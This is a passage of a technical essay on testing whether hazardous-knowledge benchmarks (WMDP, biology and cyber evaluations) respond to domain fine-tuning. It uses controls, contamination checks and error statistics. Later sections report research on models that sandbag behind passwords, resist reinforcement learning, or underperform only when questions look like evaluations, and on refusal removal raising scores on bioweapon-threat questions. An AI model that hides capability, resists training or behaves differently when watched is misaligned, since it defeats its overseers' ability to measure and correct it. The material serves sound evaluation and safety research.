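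Starting from a helpful-only variant avoids most of the problem, because few refusals remain for the training to change. The evaluator should still remeasure the attempt rate after training, for both the domain-fine-tuned variant and the matched control. Another option is to hold refusals constant. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a training method that kept a Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests above 98%. Without the protection, the same training cut the rate to between 25% and 31%. This method would suit a developer who wants to keep a product safe, but not a test of knowledge, because the evaluator would learn nothing from the refused questions. The protected models also did somewhat worse on ordinary tasks.

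### Testing whether the model learned

The evaluator needs a list of facts from the training material and a set of questions about them, written by someone who has not seen the benchmark. The model answers these questions before and after training. If its score doesn't rise, the evaluator hasn't shown that the variant belongs to the known-high group, so an unchanged benchmark score is not evidence about the benchmark.

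Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, carried out a harmless version of this test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match medical terms to their catalogue numbers, such as ataxia (loss of coordination) to HP:0001251. The model matched 2.8% of 800 such pairs correctly at the start and learned 71.9% over 20 passes through the training data. They also trained it on 400 pairs from a second catalogue and withheld another 400. After training, the model correctly matched 5.8% of the withheld pairs it had got wrong at the start.

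The gap between 71.9% and 5.8% is what an evaluator would hope to see, because practice with the format alone should have helped with the withheld pairs too. The two figures come from different catalogues, though, so this isn't a strict comparison. Both also count a pair as correct once the model first gives the right number, even if it gets the pair wrong later. An evaluator should test the finished model, since that is the version the benchmark will be run on.

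Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also looked for signs that the model already partly knew a fact. Before training, they asked each question 50 times, with some randomness in the answers, and counted the fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. By the end of training, the model had acquired 98.4% of the facts with latent knowledge, after an average of 2.9 passes, and 69.7% of the others, after an average of 11.4. So training did teach facts the model showed no sign of knowing, but it took much longer. A score that jumps almost immediately is more likely to reflect knowledge the model already had.

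Evaluators could use the same check on their own facts, but only with open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 50 tries.

The independent test should also use the benchmark's own format and at least one other. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became retrievable during a model's training. When the model could already retrieve a fact in another format, it could also retrieve it by the expected point in 72.3% of cases with multiple-choice questions, but only 49.7% with open questions and 31.9% with sentence completion. A variant might therefore have learned a fact but be unable to retrieve it in the benchmark's format. Testing in that format helps avoid mistaking this for a fault in the benchmark, and testing in another shows whether the learning is tied to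 one format.

Fine-tuning will hardly change a model's score on a benchmark that tests something else, even if the model learned the material well. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents improve with experience, notes that a flat score doesn't show that an agent can't learn if its training was unrelated to the test. It also notes that a gain may come from reusing a template when the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly. The benchmark specifies in advance which scoring points the training bears on.

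A hazard evaluator can separately score the questions that the training material bears on. If it bears on 30 of a benchmark's 200 questions, and the variant improves by 40 points on those 30, the total rises by only 6 points. Someone other than the person preparing the training data should mark the 30 questions, so that the benchmark doesn't influence the choice of material.

| Score on the taught facts | Score on the benchmark | What the evaluator can conclude |
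|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The benchmark may respond to knowledge, if the matched control gains less |
| Rises | Flat | Evidence against the benchmark, if it covers the taught material |
| Flat | Rises | Practice, recovered knowledge or contamination is more likely than learning |
| Flat | Flat | Nothing about the benchmark |

The test has to be large enough to detect an improvement. With 314 answers, the margin of error on a single score is up to 5.5 points, so a 4-point improvement would not be convincing. Test questions about hazardous facts need the same protection as the benchmark. The evaluator can reduce the risk by testing harmless facts from the same papers, provided the training teaches them in the same way.

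### Keeping the benchmark out of the training data

Contamination means that the training data contains benchmark questions or close copies of them. The model may then recall an answer without understanding the subject. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, reviews how contamination happens. A search for matching text misses paraphrased questions and training sets derived from the benchmark.

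Domain fine-tuning makes contamination harder to define, because the evaluator wants the model to learn what the benchmark asks about. If a virology paper in the training data contains a fact that answers a benchmark question, a correct answer is still evidence that the benchmark responds to knowledge. But if the training data contains the question itself, the model may have only memorized that the answer is option C. The evaluator should therefore remove benchmark questions from the training data, but keep and record the facts that answer them.

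*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, screened all 1,535 of its training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It checked for identical stretches of text, then near-duplicates, then tasks with the same meaning. It used each task's full text because a summary could have dropped the detail that revealed a match.

The comparison left out the reference answers. For a hazard benchmark, this means that whoever screens the training data doesn't need to see the answers, but the screening would miss a passage that gives an answer without resembling the question. If the benchmark is secret, its owner could run the comparison and return only the list of training items to remove. Questions from public benchmarks such as WMDP may also have been in the original model's pretraining data, which the evaluator can't screen.

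*BAITBENCH* also points out that repeatedly querying the same test and acting on the results can cause contamination, even with no test data in the training set. An evaluator who saves 36 versions of a variant and keeps the one with the best WMDP score has partly fitted the variant to WMDP. The independent test of taught facts is the right basis for choosing a version.

A prompt can carry answers too. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined an experiment that put an optimised string of 100 tokens before each of nearly 1,300 biology questions from WMDP and reached about 55% accuracy. Choosing one of four options takes 2 bits of information:

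1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, which is in principle enough for the answers, though that doesn't prove it contained them. In their own test, however, Feng and colleagues optimised a string on a copy of a small Llama model that had memorised the questions, and the same string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Evaluators should avoid tuning prompts on benchmark questions, especially for only one of the models they are comparing.

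### Separating recovered knowledge from new knowledge

Research on unlearning offers a way to separate these two. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, and researchers want to know whether the knowledge is gone or merely hidden. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) addressed this by retraining an unlearned model on some of the lost facts and testing it on others. The facts, such as the years of unrelated events, could not be inferred from one another. If the model could then recall facts it had not been retrained on, it must have held them all along.

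Most of their experiments used a small Llama 3 model, with 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. They measured the result with a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are for the untaught facts. For knowledge from pretraining, including a filtered version of WMDP, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. This rate somewhat overstates recovery, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one 53%, the rate would be 88%, but a model that only guessed would still have a rate of 42%. Without the 25 points expected from guessing in each score, the rate falls from 88% to 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

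Deeb and Roger also ran the control needed for this inference. They invented people with random birth years, took a model that had never seen these people, and trained it on some of the birth years. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above guessing. They report the best result from many training settings, so luck could explain much of that margin.

Retraining doesn't always recover suppressed knowledge. When a model had learned the invented birthdays through fine-tuning, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from fine-tuning are less deeply embedded in a model than facts from pretraining. They also warn that a model could hide each fact separately, in which case retraining on some wouldn't reveal the others. The retraining test works only for independent facts, so it can't test a skill such as programming.

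Feng and colleagues later challenged the assumption that the facts are independent. They fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions about invented authors and tested it on questions about other invented authors. The model predated these authors, so it couldn't have known about them, yet its accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly. They attributed the rise to accidental regularities in the data. Better accuracy on facts a model wasn't taught in fine-tuning is therefore evidence of recovery only if a model that never knew those facts doesn't improve after the same training.

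Some recoveries are too large for this explanation. Feng and colleagues cite a result by Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning had reduced a model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 29.9%. Training on five examples from outside the forgotten material, too few to teach hundreds of facts, raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that training on either WMDP biology or WMDP cybersecurity restored suppressed knowledge in the other field, while training on irrelevant data didn't. Virology papers don't cover software vulnerabilities, so an improvement in both fields points to something other than new knowledge.

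Training restores more of the lost facts when the data is closer to them, but the result is then weaker evidence that the model still held those facts. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that training on the forgotten examples themselves was far more effective than training on indirect substitutes, possibly because it simply teaches the facts again.

A low score that persists after retraining is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost the knowledge or may be broken more generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model. Two that had kept their general behaviour regained 27 and 30 points on WMDP, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. The collapsed versions appeared to have unlearned successfully, but they scored low because they were broken.

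Before training a domain-fine-tuned variant, the evaluator can set aside a random part of the fact list. If scores then rise on the taught facts but not on the withheld ones, the model has learned something new. If both rise by the same amount, the training mostly improved the format of the model's answers, its access to knowledge it already had, or its effort. The withheld facts should be as difficult and obscure as the taught ones, which random selection ensures if the list is long enough.

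### Ability that a model hides on purpose

Fine-tuning can also bring out a model's hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know what such a model can do with the password, they can check whether fine-tuning recovers its full ability without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to do this. Training on one hidden ability sometimes recovered others, even those locked behind different passwords.

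A large gain from a small amount of domain training is therefore suspicious, because the original model may have been sandbagging and the fine-tuning may have stopped it. The method was less reliable without high-quality demonstrations, which could be a problem if the model's hidden ability exceeds the ability of the people writing them.

Fine-tuning has done less well in more recent experiments. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), supervised fine-tuning brought two password-locked Mistral models to between 18% and 39% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of training. Five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, brought the same models to 58% and 51%. Fine-tuning can therefore leave much of a model's ability hidden, so an evaluator should try worked examples first.

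*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it answers, using about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged responses. On held-out questions, this recovered about as much of the sandbagged capability as fine-tuning did. Such methods could help evaluators tell whether domain training added knowledge or only brought out what the model already knew. If they raise a model's score before any domain training, a later gain of the same size need not reflect new knowledge. However, the method requires an example of the model answering honestly, which an evaluator may not have.

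### Models that resist training

A model could also prevent training from working. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model produces, so there is nothing to reward if the model never makes a good attempt. Jang and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They built models that do it and then tried to recover the suppressed ability with reinforcement learning.

Training did not stop some of the models from underperforming. On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy rose from 25% to over 50% for a model that deliberately chose wrong answers, but stayed flat for one that followed a fixed rule unrelated to the subject. Another model underperformed only when a label marked the question as part of an evaluation. During training it used its search tool more often, but its accuracy on the labelled questions fell. Its accuracy improved normally without the label, which shows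 that the training worked.

Supervised training overcame the resistance because it doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. On the labelled WMDP questions, accuracy rose from 80% to 98% after ten training steps. A resistant programming model took about 100 steps. The researchers used demonstrations of good answers, which may not be available for evaluating a more capable model.

These models were built to resist training and reasoned openly about doing so, which also made them easy for AI monitors to spot. The study found that frontier models can reason about holding back their attempts when they have enough information about their training, and that they did so more often when they discovered the information themselves. It doesn't show that released models resist training. Still, a lack of improvement under reinforcement learning is only weak evidence that a model has no further capability.

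If a variant doesn't improve on the facts it was taught, the evaluator can look for the cause. It helps to have mixed some invented, harmless facts into the training, like the made-up birthdays Deeb and Roger used. No model can know these beforehand, so testing the variant on them shows whether the training can teach anything at all.

| Possible reason for a flat score | How to check |
|---|---|
| The training was too weak | See whether the model learned the invented facts |
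| The training damaged the model | Compare its scores on unrelated tests before and after |
| The model learned the facts in another form | Ask about them in several formats |
| The model is hiding what it knows | Put worked examples in the prompt, and compare questions with and without signs of an evaluation |
| The model resists reinforcement learning | Try supervised training, and run the same reinforcement learning on a different model |

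## Measuring how much of the gain is added knowledge

A domain-fine-tuned variant that has demonstrably learned its material should outscore the released model on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. But if it does so by 30 points, some of those points may come from its willingness to answer, and some from practice with exam questions. To find out how many come from added knowledge, an evaluator has to test two other models.

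### Four models on the same questions

The four models are the safety-trained model, its helpful-only variant, and two further-trained copies of that variant. One copy gets training on material from the hazardous field. The other, the matched control, gets the same amount and format of training on other subjects. On the invented benchmark of 200 questions, with refusals counted as wrong, the four might score as follows.

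| Model | Correct | Score | Change from the row above | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 66 | 33% | | |
| Helpful-only | 98 | 49% | +16 points | Refusals |
| Helpful-only with matched control training | 106 | 53% | +4 points | Training as such |
| Helpful-only with domain training | 126 | 63% | +10 points | Domain content |

The last ten points are the knowledge gain if the two fine-tuned models attempt about the same share of the questions. Without the control, the evaluator would compare 63% with 49% and attribute all 14 points to knowledge.

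The effect of training itself can be much larger than four points. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then trained every model on the benchmark's own questions. They supplied the correct answer to only one question, and on the rest they rewarded each model for agreeing with its own most common answer. After this training, the average gap almost disappeared.

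One fine-tuned model, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so practice doesn't erase every difference. A control can remove the effect of familiarity and leave the effect of knowledge only if this is true. However, these were mathematics tests, and familiarity may matter less on a test of facts.

### What the control has to match

The review *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) lists differences in the amount and preparation of training data among the factors that confound comparisons between models. The control should therefore start from the same helpful-only checkpoint as the domain-fine-tuned variant and have the same training settings, length of text, and mix of documents and practice questions. If the variant practised on 500 four-option questions, the control needs 500 four-option questions about another subject.

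What the knowledge gain includes depends on the subject the control was trained on. If the control was trained on medieval history, the ten points include any general biology the other model learned. If it was trained on harmless plant biology, the ten points are closer to the gain from hazardous knowledge alone. Using both controls would show how much of the gain comes from general biology.

Two reasonable choices of control material can give different results. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on one mathematics benchmark varied by over 16%. If another control dataset had produced a score of 57% in the invented example, the knowledge gain would have been six points instead of ten. An evaluator who can test several control datasets should report the range.

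Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used a different control. They had a small Llama model answer the questions in two general-purpose training sets, then trained it on its own answers. A hazard evaluator could do the same with the domain training questions, which would train the control on the same subject and format without adding new information. But a model's own answers are already familiar to it, so any effect of training on unfamiliar text would still count towards the knowledge gain.

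Prompts can also favour one model. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with the general models they came from. Using one fixed prompt for every model overstated the benefit of medical training. They instead chose the best prompt for each model separately, using questions outside the final test. A hazard evaluator can do the same, as long as they give both fine-tuned models the same candidate prompts and don't use any of the benchmark's questions to choose the prompts.

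### A fifth model with its refusals left in

An evaluator can also give the domain training to the safety-trained model without first removing its refusals. This fifth model shows what a user would get by fine-tuning the released model on papers from the field.

Suppose the fifth model attempts 160 of the 200 questions, up from 120 before training, and gets 102 right. Its score is 51%, 18 points above the safety-trained model's. Splitting the gap by attempts and accuracy attributes about 12 points to the additional attempts and 6 to better accuracy. Most of the extra help would then come from weaker refusals, even though the user only meant to teach the model biology.

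Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals, but the amount is hard to predict. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned one Llama and one Mistral model five times on each of two datasets of harmless instructions. In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained the same way fulfilled 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests because of chance differences between runs. Training the Llama model on its own answers weakened its refusals much less, so the new content seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process.

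To find out whether the hazardous material has an effect on refusals that the control training doesn't, the evaluator would need a sixth model, made by giving the control training to the safety-trained model. The evaluator can calculate the knowledge gain without the fifth or sixth model, but the fifth provides a check on it, because the two domain-trained models should do about equally well on the questions they both attempt. If they don't, removing the refusals may have changed how much the model learned, or the fifth model may be giving vaguer answers.

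### Whether the gain is larger than chance

The models answer the same questions, so the evaluator can compare them one question at a time. Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the domain-fine-tuned variant gets right, and c the number that only the control gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This is the paired standard error from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), written for answers that are either right or wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) divides by n − 1 at one step where Wang divides by n, which makes no visible difference with 200 questions.

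Suppose the domain-fine-tuned variant gains 30 questions and loses 10. The standard error is √(40 − 2)/200, or 3.1 points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the ten-point gain, is about 4 to 16 points. Suppose the control gains 24 questions and loses 16 compared with the helpful-only variant. Its standard error is also about 3.1 points, but the interval for its four-point gain is about −2 to 10, so the evaluator can't tell the gain from zero.

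Forty answers changed in each comparison. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16 would occur about 27% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 30 to 10 about 0.2% of the time.

The control is still necessary even though the four-point estimate is uncertain, because the true effect could equally well be eight points. At the same rate of changed answers, an evaluator would need nearly 1,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of four points.

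An unpaired comparison, which uses only the two total scores, would give a much wider interval for the ten-point difference, from about 0.4 to 19.6. Wang gives a similar example with HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Two models that each get about half the questions right must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. If the evaluator also averages many answers to each question, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

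After averaging, the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the difference between the two models' averages on each question, because ten answers to one question still count as one question. Miller also advises against making a model's answers less random to get a smaller standard error, since this can change the score itself.

Standard errors also need to account for related questions. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, for example, has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, and a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. In a test of domain training, benchmark questions that draw on the same paper also belong in one group.

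The simple formula works badly when few answers change. If none change, the standard error is zero, as though the evaluator were certain that the models are equal. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, which covers the same calculation for medical tests, cites simulations in which Tango's interval was among the best alternatives. Tango's interval would be a better choice for small groups of questions.

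The evaluator can then split the ten-point gain between questions about facts in the training material and questions about other facts. Suppose there are 100 of each.

| Questions | Gained | Lost | Knowledge gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about taught facts | 22 | 4 | +18 points | 9 to 27 |
| 100 others | 8 | 6 | +2 points | −5 to 9 |
| All 200 | 30 | 10 | +10 points | 4 to 16 |

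The gain is 16 points larger on the taught facts, with an interval from about 4 to 28. The evaluator needs to calculate this difference directly, because the two gains may be the same size even if only one of their intervals excludes zero.

### Why one fine-tuned model is a group of one

The intervals above account for variation in the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs. If the evaluator repeated the domain training with the same material, the new model might score 58% or 67%. The known-high group should consist of models with this training, and so far it contains only one.

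In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe training models to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they blamed the training data for several weeks and built five new datasets. Late in the project, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which determines some of the starting values and the order of the training data. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a spread larger than any effect of data or method they had been trying to explain.

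The usual margin of error for the 1,000-question test was 3.4 points, but this doesn't measure variation between runs. The low-scoring run also failed to produce an answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Part of its low score may therefore reflect formatting failures rather than missing knowledge.

Their three scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 points. If training runs varied that much in the invented example, the interval for the ten-point gain would widen to about −4 to 24, and a single run of each model would prove little. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs needed:

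runs of each model ≥ 2 × (3.24 × standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 3.24 corresponds to a 5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about five runs of each model, and a four-point difference about 26. These figures are rough because the standard deviation is estimated from only three scores.

The variation also depends on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on a set of language tasks. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 4.3 points on the least stable task and 0.3 on the most stable. An evaluator therefore has to measure the variation on the hazard benchmark itself. The safest way is to repeat the control training, because each extra run produces a harmless model. This is a reasonable shortcut if domain training varies by about as much, but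 checking that would still take a few domain runs.

Evaluators should report every run. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (2018) shows that even if one training method's best model scores significantly higher than another's, that doesn't prove the method is better. Comparing the best of five domain runs with a single control run would be even less reliable, because the domain training would have had five chances to produce a high score by luck.

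More runs of one model don't show whether the result holds for other models. A Qwen model may already contain most of the knowledge in the training papers while a Llama model doesn't, or it may learn better from the same format. Fraser and colleagues found that adding randomness to the answers made their Llama models fulfil more harmful requests on average but had no clear effect on their Mistral models.

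Models from one family also tend to score alike, so three sizes of Qwen aren't three independent tests. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their intervals. If training made no difference to knowledge, five independent families would all show a positive gain only about 3% of the time. But testing five families, with five domain runs and five control runs each, requires 50 fine-tuned models, half of them with hazardous training. Most evaluators will have to use fewer, and should then say that the result applies only to the models they tested.

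### Reading the knowledge gain

The table assumes that the evaluator has shown, without using the benchmark, that the variant learned the taught facts.

| Result, compared with the control | What it supports about the benchmark | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gain only on taught facts | Scores respond to knowledge of the facts in the questions | The training material contained the questions or close copies |
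| Gain on untaught hazard questions too | Scores may reflect a broader understanding of the field | Training brought back knowledge the model already had, or the list of taught facts is incomplete |
| Equal gain on unrelated benchmarks | Nothing specific to the hazard, and scores may mostly reflect general ability | The control's training material was poor and lowered its scores everywhere |
| No gain despite proven learning | Evidence against the benchmark as a measure of that knowledge, if it covers the taught facts | The question format, a lack of reasoning ability or poor tool use prevented the model from using what it learned |

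A gain only on questions about the taught facts is the clearest result in the benchmark's favour, but any competent quiz would produce the same result, and so would contamination. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no measurement made during training can distinguish a contaminated model from one that has improved. The evaluator needs evidence from outside training, such as scores on new versions of the questions written after the training material was collected. If the 18-point gain fell to 5 points on the new versions, the variant had probably memorised the wording of the original questions.

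A gain on questions the model's training didn't cover would be more impressive if it came from understanding rather than recovered knowledge. A model that has learned how a class of viruses replicates might work out facts that weren't in any paper it was trained on. But Deeb and Roger showed that training on some facts can also restore others that a model already held. Running Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's test for latent knowledge on the helpful-only variant would give some indication of which happened.

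Running both models on unrelated benchmarks shows whether the gain is specific to the field. If the domain-fine-tuned variant also beats the control by ten points in law and mathematics, training on biology papers probably didn't cause the gain, and the hazard benchmark may be measuring general ability. Desai and colleagues found signs of this in ordinary benchmarks. Model rankings often correlated as strongly between tests of different capabilities as between tests of the same capability. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

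Comparing the control with the helpful-only variant can show whether the control was damaged. If the control scores eight points below the helpful-only variant in mathematics and the domain-fine-tuned variant scores two points above it, the ten-point difference between the control and the domain-fine-tuned variant is mostly the control's loss. A ten-point difference between those two models on the hazard benchmark would then be suspect as well.

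An interval that includes zero is not enough to show that two gains are equal or that there was no gain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits, set in advance, within which a difference counts as negligible. An evaluator might set them at three percentage points either way and claim no gain only if the whole interval lies within them. With 200 questions and 40 changed answers, the interval extends six points either side, so the test could not support a claim of no gain whatever the result. The method also includes comparing a model with itself, which should show no difference, and testing a change known to have an effect. Both comparisons would help an evaluator check the scoring before interpreting a result that shows little or no difference.

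If the gain is reliably close to zero, the question format is one possible cause. Multiple-choice questions that ask for the wrong option are a particular problem. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* found that when the model could already retrieve a fact in another format, it could also retrieve that fact through such questions by the expected point in only 41.9% of cases. A benchmark with many such questions might miss much of what a variant had learned.

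The benchmark's questions may also be mainly about things the model already knew. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), a shorter study from the same group as Jeong and colleagues, notes that most medical models learned from PubMed articles, which were often already in the general models' training data. The variant could learn obscure new facts while the benchmark tested only familiar ones. Marking the questions by coverage should reveal this, because few would concern facts the helpful-only variant got wrong.

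Something other than knowledge may limit scores on practical tasks. Jeong and colleagues found that after further training on each task, medical models beat their general counterparts by an average of 1.6 points on questions about medical knowledge, but showed no significant advantage on questions about patients' notes. In cybersecurity, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) attributed most of their model's failures to general problems such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. A model with those problems could learn a great deal about software vulnerabilities and still fail at the same point in every task as before.

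To test for this, the evaluator can give the control the relevant facts in its prompt. If it still does no better, missing knowledge isn't limiting its score, and the evaluator should expect a flat score after domain training. The evaluator can also split the tasks into short steps or supply working tool commands to both models. If the domain-fine-tuned variant then outscores the control, some other weakness was keeping it from using its added knowledge on the original tasks. The benchmark could still be a good measure of whether a model can carry out a whole operation, but it would be a poor measure of how much hazardous knowledge the model has.

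## Results from domain-fine-tuned models in biology and cybersecurity

Developers rarely publish scores for a released model, a helpful-only variant and a domain-fine-tuned variant on the same questions. The fullest set comes from OpenAI, which tested all three before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues describe the experiments, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds details about the tests. The study has no matched control, so it can't be used to calculate a knowledge gain. But it shows roughly how many points came from compliance, a web browser and further training. In biology, compliance and the browser mattered most.

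### How OpenAI prepared the versions

A company can't withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate the highest capability a hostile group could reach with gpt-oss. They assumed that the group had skilled engineers, could collect specialist data and could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This aim makes the study hard to use for checking benchmarks, because estimating a maximum means using every method that might raise the score, preferably all at once, while checking a benchmark requires changing one thing at a time.

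The researchers started from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b that was about as capable as the released model. The helpful-only version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its ability on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They then trained one version further in biology and another in cybersecurity, mainly by reinforcement learning.

The biology versions were evaluated on four tests. One is a set of long-form threat questions like those OpenAI gave o1. The other three are proxies. One is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a field and seldom write down. In ProtocolQA, the task is to find the error in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task with procedures that experts transcribed from their own work and that are not available online.

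| Version | Long-form threat questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model (near-final checkpoint) | 0% | 68.0% | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Helpful-only | 62.5% | 67.0% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| Helpful-only, with browser | 66.9% | 75.4% | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Helpful-only, with browser and biology training | 71.5% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 25.7% |
| Human experts | About 20% | 80% | 54% | 36.4% |

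The expert scores were calculated in different ways. The 80% for tacit knowledge is the score of the experts' most common answers, and a single expert needed only 63% to be in the top fifth. The 36.4% for TroubleshootingBench is the score an expert needed to be in the top fifth. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI also gives the median expert's score, 42%, which is still well above the score of every version of gpt-oss.

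### What each change added

Subtracting each row from the next gives the contribution of each change, in percentage points.

| Change | Long-form threat questions | Tacit knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | +62.5 | −1.0 | −4.0 | +0.7 |
| Browser added | +4.4 | +8.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Biology training added | +4.6 | +0.3 | +2.6 | +1.1 |

On the long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The helpful-only version scored three times as high as the experts before the model had any biology training. An evaluator who compared only the released model and the biology-trained version would see a gain of 71.5 points and might credit the training with all of it, although 87% of the gain came from removing refusals.

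The released model refused few questions on the three proxy tests, and OpenAI checked that it never refused on ProtocolQA. Refusals therefore can't explain why the helpful-only version scored four points lower on that test. The difference is about four questions out of 108, so it may be chance, or the model may have lost a little ability along with its refusals. The final version scores 5.7 points higher than the helpful-only version but only 1.7 points higher than the released model, so how successful the biology training looks depends on which of the two is the baseline.

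The browser helped most with tacit knowledge. Some of those questions require knowing people in the field or tracking down whoever wrote the relevant papers, and a browser makes the second much easier. Without one, gpt-oss is poor at recalling obscure facts, and it got 16.8% on SimpleQA, a general test of short factual questions. The 75% it reached on tacit knowledge is a fair estimate of what a user with internet access could get, but it overstates what the model itself knows.

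The gains seen with biology training are too small to distinguish from zero on the shorter tests. At 25% accuracy, the margin of error for one score is about 8 points with 108 questions and 12 points with 52, the number OpenAI used from TroubleshootingBench. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires results for each question. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the helpful-only training and the browser, and they don't claim a large effect from the biology training.

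### Why the last step is not a knowledge gain

Even a larger gain in the last step would not have isolated knowledge. The biology run combined several kinds of material:

- the data that had made the model helpful-only
- web research tasks from the training of OpenAI's Deep Research product
- public biology benchmarks, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions
- OpenAI's own biology and chemistry datasets
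- laboratory procedures into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors

The score could have risen because the model refused even less, searched better, had more practice with exam questions or knew more biology. A matched control model would have needed training on the same compliance data, the same web research tasks and an equal number of practice questions from another field. OpenAI had no reason to make one, because an attacker would not care why the score rose.

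WMDP, BioLP-Bench and the biology part of GPQA cannot be used to test what this version learned, because the model was trained on their questions.

OpenAI didn't train on the four tests in the table, but some of the training material was close to them. It included another part of LAB-Bench, the benchmark that ProtocolQA comes from. Gryphon Scientific helped to write both the tacit knowledge test and a training dataset on tacit knowledge. The training task that used procedures with errors added by o3 was almost the same as ProtocolQA. OpenAI included it because debugging was where the model lagged furthest behind experts, but the model still gained only 2.6 points on ProtocolQA. One possible reason is that o3, which added the errors, isn't an expert debugger itself.

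The browser can also hide learning, because the model's score stays the same if it learns a fact that it could already look up. The 0.3-point gain on tacit knowledge may therefore understate how much the training taught. To check, an evaluator would have to test the biology-trained version and a matched control with their browsers off. Browsing can also inflate scores if the model finds the answer key, so OpenAI blocked sites likely to contain answers, used a classifier to look for cheating and reviewed the runs it flagged.

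Readers can calculate the refusal gap partly because of an outside review of the method, which METR (2025) conducted under a nondisclosure agreement. METR asked OpenAI for refusal rates before and after the training, and for how many failures came from refusals and how many from lack of ability. OpenAI published separate results for the helpful-only version, and METR considers its request met. Those results don't include an attempt rate for each test, so readers can separate attempts from accuracy only where the released model always refused or never did.

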